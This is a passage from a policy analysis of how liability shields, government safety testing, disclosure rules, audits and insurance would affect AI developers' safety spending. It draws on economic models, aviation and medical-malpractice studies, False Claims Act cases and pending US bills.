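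The share in the model is what the developer itself pays, so under a government indemnity it could be close to zero even if victims were fully compensated. Insurance has a similar effect unless the insurer charges careless companies more.

The model also assumes that the company pays whether or not it was careless, whereas most claims against AI developers will rest on negligence. Suppose courts consider $69 million of safety spending reasonable, so a developer that spends this much owes nothing. If a shield leaves negligent developers paying half the harm, a developer can spend $69 million, or spend $35 million and expect to pay $50 million in damages, for a total of $85 million. It therefore keeps spending $69 million. If its share falls to a quarter, spending nothing becomes cheaper, because it expects to pay only $50 million in damages. Negligence law can therefore sustain safety spending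 under a partial shield, but only if courts know how much care is reasonable, which is doubtful for a technology this new.

### Adding a government test

Suppose the government introduces a test that removes half of the risk the developer leaves, and the developer knows this in advance. With full liability, the developer cuts its safety spending from $69 million to $35 million, and the chance of an accident stays at 0.5 percent.

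This happens because the test halves the value of the developer's own safety work. A million dollars still removes 2 percent of the remaining risk, but only half as much risk remains. The developer still stops spending when its expected damages fall to $50 million, and it now reaches that point with half the spending. The developer keeps the savings, while the public pays for the test. Society gains only if the test costs less than the $35 million that the developer no longer spends.

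The cancellation is exact only under the assumption that every million removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. If p(x) were 0.02/(1 + x/50), later spending would remove a smaller percentage than earlier spending. A fully liable developer would then cut its spending from $50 million to $21 million when government testing began, and the risk would fall from 1 percent to 0.7 percent, rather than to the 0.5 percent it would have reached without the cut. Some crowding-out is likely whenever government testing replaces part of a developer's own safety work, but it need not be complete.

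A government test can increase the risk of an accident if it also lets the developer shift blame to the tester. With the original numbers, if juries assign half the fault for an accident to the immune government tester, the developer pays for only half the harm. The test has also removed half the risk, so the developer spends nothing on safety. The chance of an accident is then 1 percent, twice what it would be with full liability and no test. But if the developer already paid so little for accidents that it spent nothing on safety, it has no spending to cut, and the test reduces the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent.

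Voluntary testing usually works differently. CAISI's tests remove no risk by themselves, because only the developer can fix the faults they reveal. But they make the developer's safety spending more effective, because its engineers spend less time looking for faults. Suppose each million spent removes about 4 percent of the remaining risk with the testers' help, instead of 2 percent.

| Share of harm the developer pays | No test | Test removes half the risk | Test shows the developer what to fix |
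|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Spends $69 million; risk 0.5% | Spends $35 million; risk 0.5% | Spends $52 million; risk 0.25% |
| 50% | Spends $35 million; risk 1% | Spends nothing; risk 1% | Spends $35 million; risk 0.5% |
| 25% | Spends nothing; risk 2% | Spends nothing; risk 1% | Spends $17 million; risk 1% |

If a test shows the developer what to fix, the risk in every row is halved. The fully liable developer spends somewhat less than before, because it needs less money to reach a low level of risk. The developer that pays for only a quarter of the harm starts spending, because safety work is now better value for money.

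Testers may also show a developer that its model is more dangerous than it thought. Shavell considers a regulator that knows something about the risk that companies do not, as government testers with classified information might. If a fully liable developer believed its risk was half the true figure, it would spend $35 million and unknowingly leave a 1 percent chance of an accident. After learning the true risk, it would spend $69 million. A reassuring result could lead a developer to spend less. That would be sensible if the test covered the danger in question, but a mistake if, for instance, the developer cut spending on chemical-plant risks after passing a test on cyberattacks.

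OpenAI and Anthropic fixed flaws that CAISI reported to them, which suggests that current testing mostly helps developers fix problems. But it could also be replacing some of the developers' own safety spending without anyone noticing.

### Losses larger than the company

In Shavell's own version of the model, the developer's share of the harm depends on the chance that victims sue and the assets the company has to pay them. Because a company cannot pay more than it owns, a developer worth $5 billion that could cause $10 billion of harm behaves like one that pays for half of it, even if it is certain to be sued and no law protects it. If the chance of a suit is only 50 percent, its share falls to a quarter and it spends nothing on safety.

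The shortfall in safety spending widens as the possible harm grows. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could cause $100 billion of harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would spend $184 million on safety and cut the chance of an accident to 0.05 percent. Because it can lose only $10 billion, it spends $69 million and leaves the chance ten times as high.

Bankruptcy already caps what a company can lose, which limits how much a legal shield can weaken its incentive to be careful. A law that capped claims at $20 billion would make no difference to a company worth $10 billion. Shields weaken incentives most for accidents that the company could otherwise have paid for, such as a leak that kills sixty people. For a catastrophe, liability is a weak incentive with or without a shield. An industry pool like the one under the Price-Anderson Act would get more money to victims, but it would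 make a developer more careful only if the developer's contributions depended on its conduct.

Shavell proposes combining liability with a mandatory minimum standard of care. In his numerical example, companies could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best single standard would make every company spend $86.12 on care. If companies have $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued, liability alone works better than that standard, but using both is best. The standard should then be reduced to $70, because most companies will spend more than the minimum to avoid damages. If companies have only $60,000 in assets and a 50 percent chance of being sued, the standard alone is best.

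The example suggests that exchanging liability for testing is risky. A legislature that shields developers from liability pushes them toward the case in which only a strict minimum standard works. A voluntary test is not such a standard, because a developer, unlike a polluting plant in Gujarat, can fail it and keep operating.

### Small aircraft after 1994

Economists test whether companies and people actually behave this way by studying changes in liability law that affect some of them and not others. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 was one such change. Lawsuits had helped drive Cessna and Beech out of making small planes and Piper into bankruptcy, so Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. About 65 percent of the American fleet was already over that age limit when the law took effect.

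*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that planes had fewer accidents once their owners could no longer sue the manufacturer. Tabarrok put the reduction at about 13.6 percent in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). An earlier version of the paper (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and estimated a reduction of about 11 percent. The estimate was nearly the same for planes whose manufacturers were shielded from 1994 and for planes that turned 18 later. The effect disappeared when the economists reran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, which suggests that the law caused the reduction, rather than something else about old planes. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 gave a similar result but was too imprecise to rule out chance.

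Owners retired old planes sooner and flew less at night. Pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. This fits the theory, because the people who now bore more of the losses from a crash took more care.

The manufacturers had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them, so design changes are unlikely to explain the study's results. The study therefore doesn't show that shielding manufacturers from liability makes them build safer products. It also can't show how a manufacturer would behave if it were shielded while designing a new plane, because new planes remained under the old rules for their first 18 years.

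For AI, the result is most relevant to business customers. A hospital that could not sue a model's developer might check the model's advice more carefully, much as pilots started filing flight plans. But a hospital can do little about a fault inside the model itself, and the people living near a chemical plant can do nothing. An AI developer can also keep changing its model long after selling it, so a shield would affect the developer's care as well as the customer's. The study measures only the customer's response, which is the more encouraging of the two.

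Experience in aviation also suggests that too much liability is dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new small aircraft by 90 percent. Pilots kept flying old planes, and the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Some people bought homebuilt planes, which crashed more often. An AI developer facing heavy liability might similarly delay a safer model, or lose users to downloadable models with no company to sue. The comparison is weaker for models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can replace them in a day, while the average small plane was more than 24 years old.

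### Caps on damages for medical malpractice

Doctors are a better comparison than pilots in one respect, because malpractice reforms reduce doctors' own liability. Many states have capped the damages that injured patients can recover for pain and suffering. If the theory is right, doctors in those states should make more mistakes.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after states capped malpractice damages. They studied Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which adopted caps between 2003 and 2005. In a working paper that Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed for the law journal Jotwell, they compared these states with 26 that had no new caps and found an increase of 10 to 15 percent. Injuries rose gradually, and deaths did not visibly rise. The injury counts came from hospital billing records, which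 miss many cases, and Zabinski and Black acknowledged that some other change in the five states could have caused the increase.

*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found no evidence that caps on damages made care worse. Frakes and Jena's 2014 working paper used national hospital records from 1979 to 2005 to track deaths from conditions such as heart attacks, hospital stays that good earlier care would have prevented, and injuries to mothers in childbirth. The average effects were close to zero, but the data are also consistent with modest increases of about 4 to 7 percent, depending on the measure.

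Most other research has produced findings closer to Frakes and Jena's. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes, Blumenkranz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability and five found limited evidence of one. Results were more evenly divided for other measures, such as patient-safety records, where five of 12 studies found some significant link. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) considered more than 100 pieces of evidence about malpractice reform and concluded that caps generally do not harm patients. A hospital association funded that review, though its conclusion is consistent with the earlier review's. Caps may well cause some additional nonfatal mistakes, but the evidence does not support a large effect on deaths.

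The lack of a large effect is less surprising given how little doctors expect to pay even without a cap. Engstrom notes that only about 2 percent of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six of those with a good claim gets nothing. Insurance covers most of the damages that are paid, usually for a premium that does not depend on the individual doctor's record. In Shavell's terms, doctors already bear only a tiny share of the harm's cost, so a cap can hardly reduce their care.

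An AI developer might be in a similar position for small, scattered harms, such as bad advice that a user never traces to the model. But if a large accident left sixty families bereaved, they would almost certainly sue, and the developer's insurance might cover only a fraction of their claims. A liability shield could therefore change a developer's behavior more than a damages cap changes a doctor's. This is an inference from the theory that the malpractice studies cannot confirm.

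Frakes and Jena also found that the content of the law mattered more than the size of the damages. About 14 states began judging doctors by national standards instead of local custom. Care improved where it had been poor and did not decline where it had been better than average, even though the legal standard there was now lower. AI has few settled customs, so developers may similarly respond more to a clear rule about what a careful company does than to larger damages. A government test could help supply that rule if courts treated the precautions it checked as a minimum.

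### Doctors whom patients could not sue

One medical study examines something closer to a complete liability shield connected with government. Active-duty members of the US military cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue over care at a civilian hospital under contract with the military. Their relatives can sue in either place. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) summarizes how Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used these differences and the closing of some base hospitals to study care between 2003 and 2013.

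Patients who could not sue received about 5 percent less hospital care and 22 percent fewer diagnostic tests. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients were more likely to die or return to the hospital, though they did not consider this finding conclusive. Doctors would probably have ordered many of the missing tests mainly to protect themselves.

The fall in testing is the finding most relevant to AI, because a developer with full immunity might also test less. Whether that would matter depends on how useful the extra tests are. Doctors already know a good deal about heart attacks, and one more scan of a healthy young soldier seldom reveals much. Developers know far less about how a new model will fail, and a flaw they miss can affect every customer at once. Military doctors also have professional training, fixed salaries and superiors who can discipline them, while an AI company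 racing to release a product has fewer such restraints.

### Reputation, contracts, employees and investors

The military doctors show that people can take care without the threat of a lawsuit. Companies also have other reasons to avoid accidents, and the simplest way to include these in the model is to add their dollar value to the damages. Suppose a developer would pay a quarter of the $10 billion harm and lose another $2.5 billion in business after an accident. It would behave as if it paid half the harm and spend $35 million on safety, whereas with damages alone it would spend nothing.

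A developer's reputational losses depend on people finding out what happened and blaming the developer. Secrecy and a convincing claim that the government had tested the model could reduce these losses, just as a legal shield reduces damages. The developer's assets also limit them, because a company that has gone bankrupt loses nothing more from a damaged reputation.

Customers can reward safety before anything goes wrong. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, models a developer that sells access to its model to competing businesses. It finds that the developer can gain from safety even if accidents do not hurt its reputation, because the businesses negotiate over how much access is worth to them. Competition also tends to make those businesses invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. But customers will pay only to avoid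 harms that would hurt them. A chemical company cares about leaks at its plant, for example, but a company that sends advertising messages may not care much whether its model deceives people.

A government customer can strengthen or weaken developers' incentives to make their models safe. The Pentagon could refuse to buy a model that makes too many mistakes, which would be a stronger incentive than most lawsuits. But its dispute with Anthropic gave other developers a reason to keep quiet about their models' weaknesses.

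Employees have influence because skilled AI researchers are hard to replace. But after staff protests led Google to leave the Maven project, Palantir took over much of the work, so the protests mostly changed which company did it. Employees who own shares also have a financial interest in a fast release.

Investors lose money when an accident destroys a company's value, and they can sue its directors, as Boeing's shareholders did, but only after the harm is done. Before an accident, investors see the cost of safety work every quarter and have little way to judge what it prevents. They also cannot lose more than they invested, so if a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt the company, they have less reason to care whether it is ten times worse.

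Competition may weaken all these motives. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), citing research on other industries, explains that companies in highly competitive markets tend to spend too little on safety when their products are expensive to develop, cheap to copy, and more valuable as more people use them. AI models fit that description. A developer that delays a release for three months of testing bears the whole cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers.

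### Why nobody has measured this for AI

The same report said in January 2025 that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. The recent work on AI is theoretical, and no study published since that report appears to have measured how much an AI developer's safety spending changes when it gains a liability shield or agrees to government testing.

One of those theories suggests that crowding-out can also happen between companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer and a specialist firm that adapts the developer's model for a particular use. A weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standard at all. One plausible reason is that the developer does less when it knows the specialist must do more, much as it might rely on a government test. Stronger standards for both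 companies can improve safety and leave both better off, because each can count on the other to do its part. This is an argument against shielding developers on the assumption that hospitals and factories will take responsibility instead, at least if the rules for hospitals and factories are weak.

The effects of liability shields and government testing on safety spending would be difficult to measure, because developers do not report that spending in a comparable way and it is often unclear what should count. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A researcher could instead count safety staff, days of testing before release or the time taken to fix reported faults, but a company could improve any of these figures without reducing the risk.

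The methods that worked for studying doctors and pilots also fit AI poorly. Zabinski and Black could compare Texas with states that had no new cap because a doctor in Texas treats patients in Texas. A frontier developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a shield in one state would affect the model's safety in all of them, leaving no unaffected states for comparison. Comparing developers with and without testing agreements would also be misleading, because the companies chose whether to sign, and the more careful ones may have been more willing to sign.

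Researchers would have a better opportunity if a law treated similar models differently for an arbitrary reason, as the 1994 law did with planes just under and just over 18 years old. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A researcher could compare companies just above and just below that threshold, but few companies train frontier models, and even fewer have revenue close to it.

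## Rules and contract terms that keep responsibility with the developer

Selling to the government can also add to a developer's liability. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a manager can't protect the company by refusing to read a bad test report.

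An insider can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of any money recovered. This could matter a great deal for AI, because the people who know that a model failed a safety test are mostly the developer's engineers. A federal judge in Florida held in 2024 that such suits are unconstitutional, though several appeals courts had upheld them.

The Justice Department has used the Act against companies that made false promises about cybersecurity. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket engine maker, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a suit by its former head of cybersecurity, who received $2.61 million. In 2025, Illumina paid $9.8 million over claims that it had sold federal agencies gene-sequencing machines with insecure software. The department said Illumina's assurances were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. An AI developer could therefore owe money for an untrue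 safety promise even if its model had not hurt anyone.

Suppose the Navy pays $20 million for a model because the developer says it has tested how the model handles conflicting alarms. The developer never ran the tests, and without them the model is worth $12 million. Under the False Claims Act, the developer owes three times the Navy's $8 million loss, or $24 million, plus penalties. An engineer who sued on the government's behalf could receive between $3.6 million and $7.2 million. A sailor injured by the model would get nothing from this suit and would have to bring a tort claim. The Act also wouldn't apply to a voluntary test for which the government pays nothing, although lying to federal testers can be a crime.

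### When the government knew and kept paying

The False Claims Act works less well once officials know about the fault. *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) began with the death of Yarushka Rivera, a teenager treated at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, for counseling by staff who mostly lacked the required licenses. The Supreme Court let her mother and stepfather argue that each bill falsely implied that the clinic was following the rules. But the broken rule had to be material, meaning likely to affect the government's decision to pay. The Court said that if the government pays in full while knowing of a violation, that is "very strong evidence" that the rule was not material.

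A whistleblower lost a case about highway guardrails this way. In 2005, Trinity Industries changed the end piece of a guardrail, which is supposed to absorb the force of a crash, without telling the Federal Highway Administration. A competitor, Joshua Harman, sued and won a jury verdict in 2014, which led to a $663 million judgment. But the agency had heard his allegations before the trial and confirmed that states could keep buying the guardrail with federal money. The Fifth Circuit threw out the judgment in 2017, mainly for that reason.

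Telling officials part of the truth may not protect a company from a lawsuit. Aerojet had told the government that it did not fully meet the security rules, but a judge let the case against it continue in 2019 because it had allegedly understated how far short it fell.

Government testing of AI could produce many disputes of this kind. If CAISI found a fault and the Army kept paying for the model, the developer would say that the government knew. The whistleblower would answer that the Army's contracting officers had never seen CAISI's confidential report. An agency that depends on one model may also keep paying because it has no replacement, even if it considers the fault serious. A contract can reduce the problem by making particular safety promises conditions of payment and stating that continued payment does not waive them. Under *Escobar*, calling a promise a condition of payment is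 relevant but not decisive, so officials would also have to object or withhold some money when they learned of a violation.

### Disclaimers and duties to disclose

Customers may mistake a government test for approval. NIST's templates forbid companies from implying endorsement, but securities law has a stronger rule. The cover of an American prospectus must state that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not approved the shares and that claiming otherwise is a crime. A similar rule could require developers to include such a statement wherever they mention a government test. This would cost almost nothing, but many people ignore boilerplate, and politicians would omit the statement when they mentioned the test on television.

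A testing agreement could go further and bar the developer from asking a jury to assign fault to the tester, so that the developer could not use the test to reduce its share of the damages. Developers would reasonably object that testers are sometimes at fault, such as when they leave an internet connection open, so the clause might exclude accidents during the test.

Under *Boyle*, a supplier that conceals a danger it knows about already loses the contractor defense, and Congress could attach the same condition to any cap or presumption it gives AI developers. Since 2008, federal contractors have also had to report credible evidence of False Claims Act violations and certain crimes connected with their contracts, or risk exclusion from future work. An AI contract could also require the developer to report serious faults it discovers after delivery.

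A developer's liability can depend on who decides whether it hid information from the government. In *Buckman* (2001), the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue a consultant under state law for misleading the FDA about bone screws, because policing that kind of fraud was the agency's job. Texas gives drug makers a presumption against liability, which they lose if they withheld important information from the FDA. But the Fifth Circuit held in 2012 that a patient can rely on that exception only if the FDA has found fraud. An AI statute that left the finding to CAISI could also fail victims, because CAISI needs developers' goodwill and might be reluctant to rule against them.

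A duty to report known flaws gives developers a reason not to look for them, so it works best alongside required tests. Because models fail in many small ways, a developer could bury one alarming report among thousands of trivial ones unless the contract set a minimum severity for reporting.

### Publication rights and assigned auditors

A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results in a federal database, generally within a year of finishing. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that only 41 percent of trials met the deadline. The government could have fined the late sponsors but had not done so. Giving testers their own right to publish may work better than requiring companies to publish, because it does not depend on the company's compliance.

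For AI, testers' right to publish their findings would need an exception for working attacks and a short delay while the developer fixes the fault. The usual objection is that companies will show less to testers who can publish. This does not always happen, since Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access without keeping a veto over METR's reports, but a developer with more to hide might well refuse such terms.

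Publication doesn't help much if the developer picks an auditor who won't look closely. Assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund worked in Gujarat. In 2010, the U.S. Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities, but the final law only ordered a study.

Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Rep. Trahan's office, licensed organizations would assess the largest developers' safety frameworks, governance and risk monitoring. The office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) adds that Congress's audit agency would report every year on whether these organizations were still independent of the AI industry. Licensing can exclude incompetent auditors, but it does not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed one, though the yearly report would at least give Congress a chance to notice.

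Companies object that audits are burdensome and put their secrets at risk. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes criticism of an "aggressive auditing regime" in a House proposal with licensed auditors and penalties of $1 million per violation. Assigning auditors would also be difficult because few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, and an official who disliked a developer could choose a hostile auditor. Selecting auditors at random from a list of qualified ones would make such abuse harder.

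### Limited safe harbors and compulsory insurance

A safe harbor reduces a company's legal liability if the company meets certain conditions. It can encourage cooperation, but a broad one also protects careless companies. Congress passed a fairly narrow one, the Y2K Act, in 1999, when many companies feared that old software would misread dates in the year 2000. The Act limited punitive damages and gave companies time to fix a fault before a customer could sue. It did not cover personal injuries, and it applied only to failures before January 1, 2003.

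That approach suits AI less well in one respect, because everyone knew what the date problem was and when it would arrive. Congress could instead protect specific kinds of cooperation between companies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies from antitrust claims over the threat information they share, Roll Call notes. A June amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would extend this idea to AI security risks. Companies could exchange information in good faith. They could also agree to delay a model's release to reduce such risks, if they first notified the attorney general. Competitors could abuse joint delays, which is a good reason for requiring notice. The amendment would protect companies only from antitrust claims, so it would not stop someone injured by a model from seeking compensation.

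Insurance addresses the risk that a developer will be unable to pay. British law requires it for self-driving cars. The insurer compensates crash victims first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so victims don't have to work out whose software failed before getting paid. A similar rule could help a hospital or bystander harmed by an AI agent, though insurers have little data for setting premiums that reflect a developer's conduct.

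It is hard to choose how much liability insurance to require. American trucking companies must generally carry at least $750,000, a minimum that dates from the 1980s, when that sum was worth about three times as much. A minimum set too low leaves victims unpaid, but one above what insurers will sell could keep smaller developers out of the market.

### The AI Safety Board bill

Most of these measures depend on an agency asking for them or a developer accepting them. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a bill that would make some of the oversight compulsory. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to new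 frontier models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

The bill went further than one Warner had introduced in July. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the earlier bill would have required developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for refusing. That minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford. The agency would then have offered guidance that companies could ignore. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* calls this arrangement "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would send models to the Energy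 Department for testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

On September 29, the day the companies signed the White House Accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the new bill by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz objected, and a single objection defeats such a request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The outcome is therefore not evidence of how a majority would have voted.

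Warner told the Senate that the bill was "as pared down as possible" and that every senator he had spoken to thought Congress needed to act. His co-sponsor Brian Schatz asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, had made a similar argument two weeks earlier in a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and continued freedom for states to go further, but did not endorse Warner's bill by name.

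Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal standard that dealt with the "patchwork" of state laws. He also warned against legislating hastily and described AI development as a race with China. Cruz was negotiating the rival Senate draft, which would displace some state laws. House Speaker Mike Johnson preferred the companies' own commitments. Trump replied "Because they're outstanding people" when asked why anyone should trust tech leaders to regulate themselves.

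Cruz's concern about concentrated authority is worth addressing, given how politics has affected CAISI. A right to appeal to a court could address it while keeping access mandatory. His complaint about haste is weaker, because Warner and others had been proposing mandatory tests for months.

The bill seems to leave liability to other laws. Roll Call's account of its terms includes no liability provision. Warner listed "agent liability" on the Senate floor among the problems Congress still had to deal with, and Hawley said he planned separate legislation on AI companies' liability.

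Even if Congress said nothing about liability, the board's standards would affect tort cases. If a developer broke a standard, victims would have strong evidence of negligence. A developer that complied might benefit from the Texas presumption for products that meet mandatory federal standards. A developer could also argue that the standards displaced state law by implication. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among safety devices. The Court barred the claim even though the statute said that complying with federal standards did not exempt anyone from liability. If Congress wants victims to keep their claims, it should say so plainly and tell the board not to treat flexibility in its standards as a reason to bar those claims.

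### Would heavier liability drive developers away?

The main objection to keeping responsibility with developers is that they might stop cooperating. Something similar happened in 1976, when the US government planned to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who then would not supply the vaccine without protection from lawsuits. That August, Congress made the government the only party that people injured by the vaccine could sue, though the government could recover its costs from a negligent manufacturer.

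AI developers have been less cautious so far. All five developers with CAISI testing agreements signed them with no publicly announced protection from lawsuits, and NIST announced three of the agreements two weeks after *Hencely*. This is weak evidence of how developers would respond to heavier liability, because they still face few judgments and may have expected the agreements to win them political favor. But it suggests that they don't need protection from lawsuits to accept the testing they have now.

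Liability can also push a company toward testing. Suppose a developer sees a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost $1 billion, and a 40 percent chance of losing the resulting lawsuit. Its expected damages are $4 million. A government test would produce evidence that raised its chance of losing to 70 percent. If the test also helped the developer cut the risk of an accident to 0.5 percent, expected damages would fall to $3.5 million, and the developer would agree to the test. If the test cut the risk only to 0.8 percent, expected damages would rise to $5.6 million, and the developer would refuse. But if juries considered it careless to refuse testing, so that an untested developer lost 80 percent of the time, expected damages without a test would be $8 million, and the developer would agree in either case.

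The best evidence on what leads companies to report their own failures comes from environmental law. The Environmental Protection Agency offers lower penalties to companies that find and report their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement or if they had immunity for what they reported. Fear of punishment and limited leniency both seem to encourage disclosure. For AI developers, this favors limited leniency for reporting a fault over immunity from liability for the harm it causes.

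Developers could not opt out of a mandatory test, but no company would have to sell to the Pentagon. A supplier facing more liability could raise its price or decline the contract, as the Supreme Court feared in *Boyle*. The government could then pay the higher price or indemnify the supplier for a specific risk.
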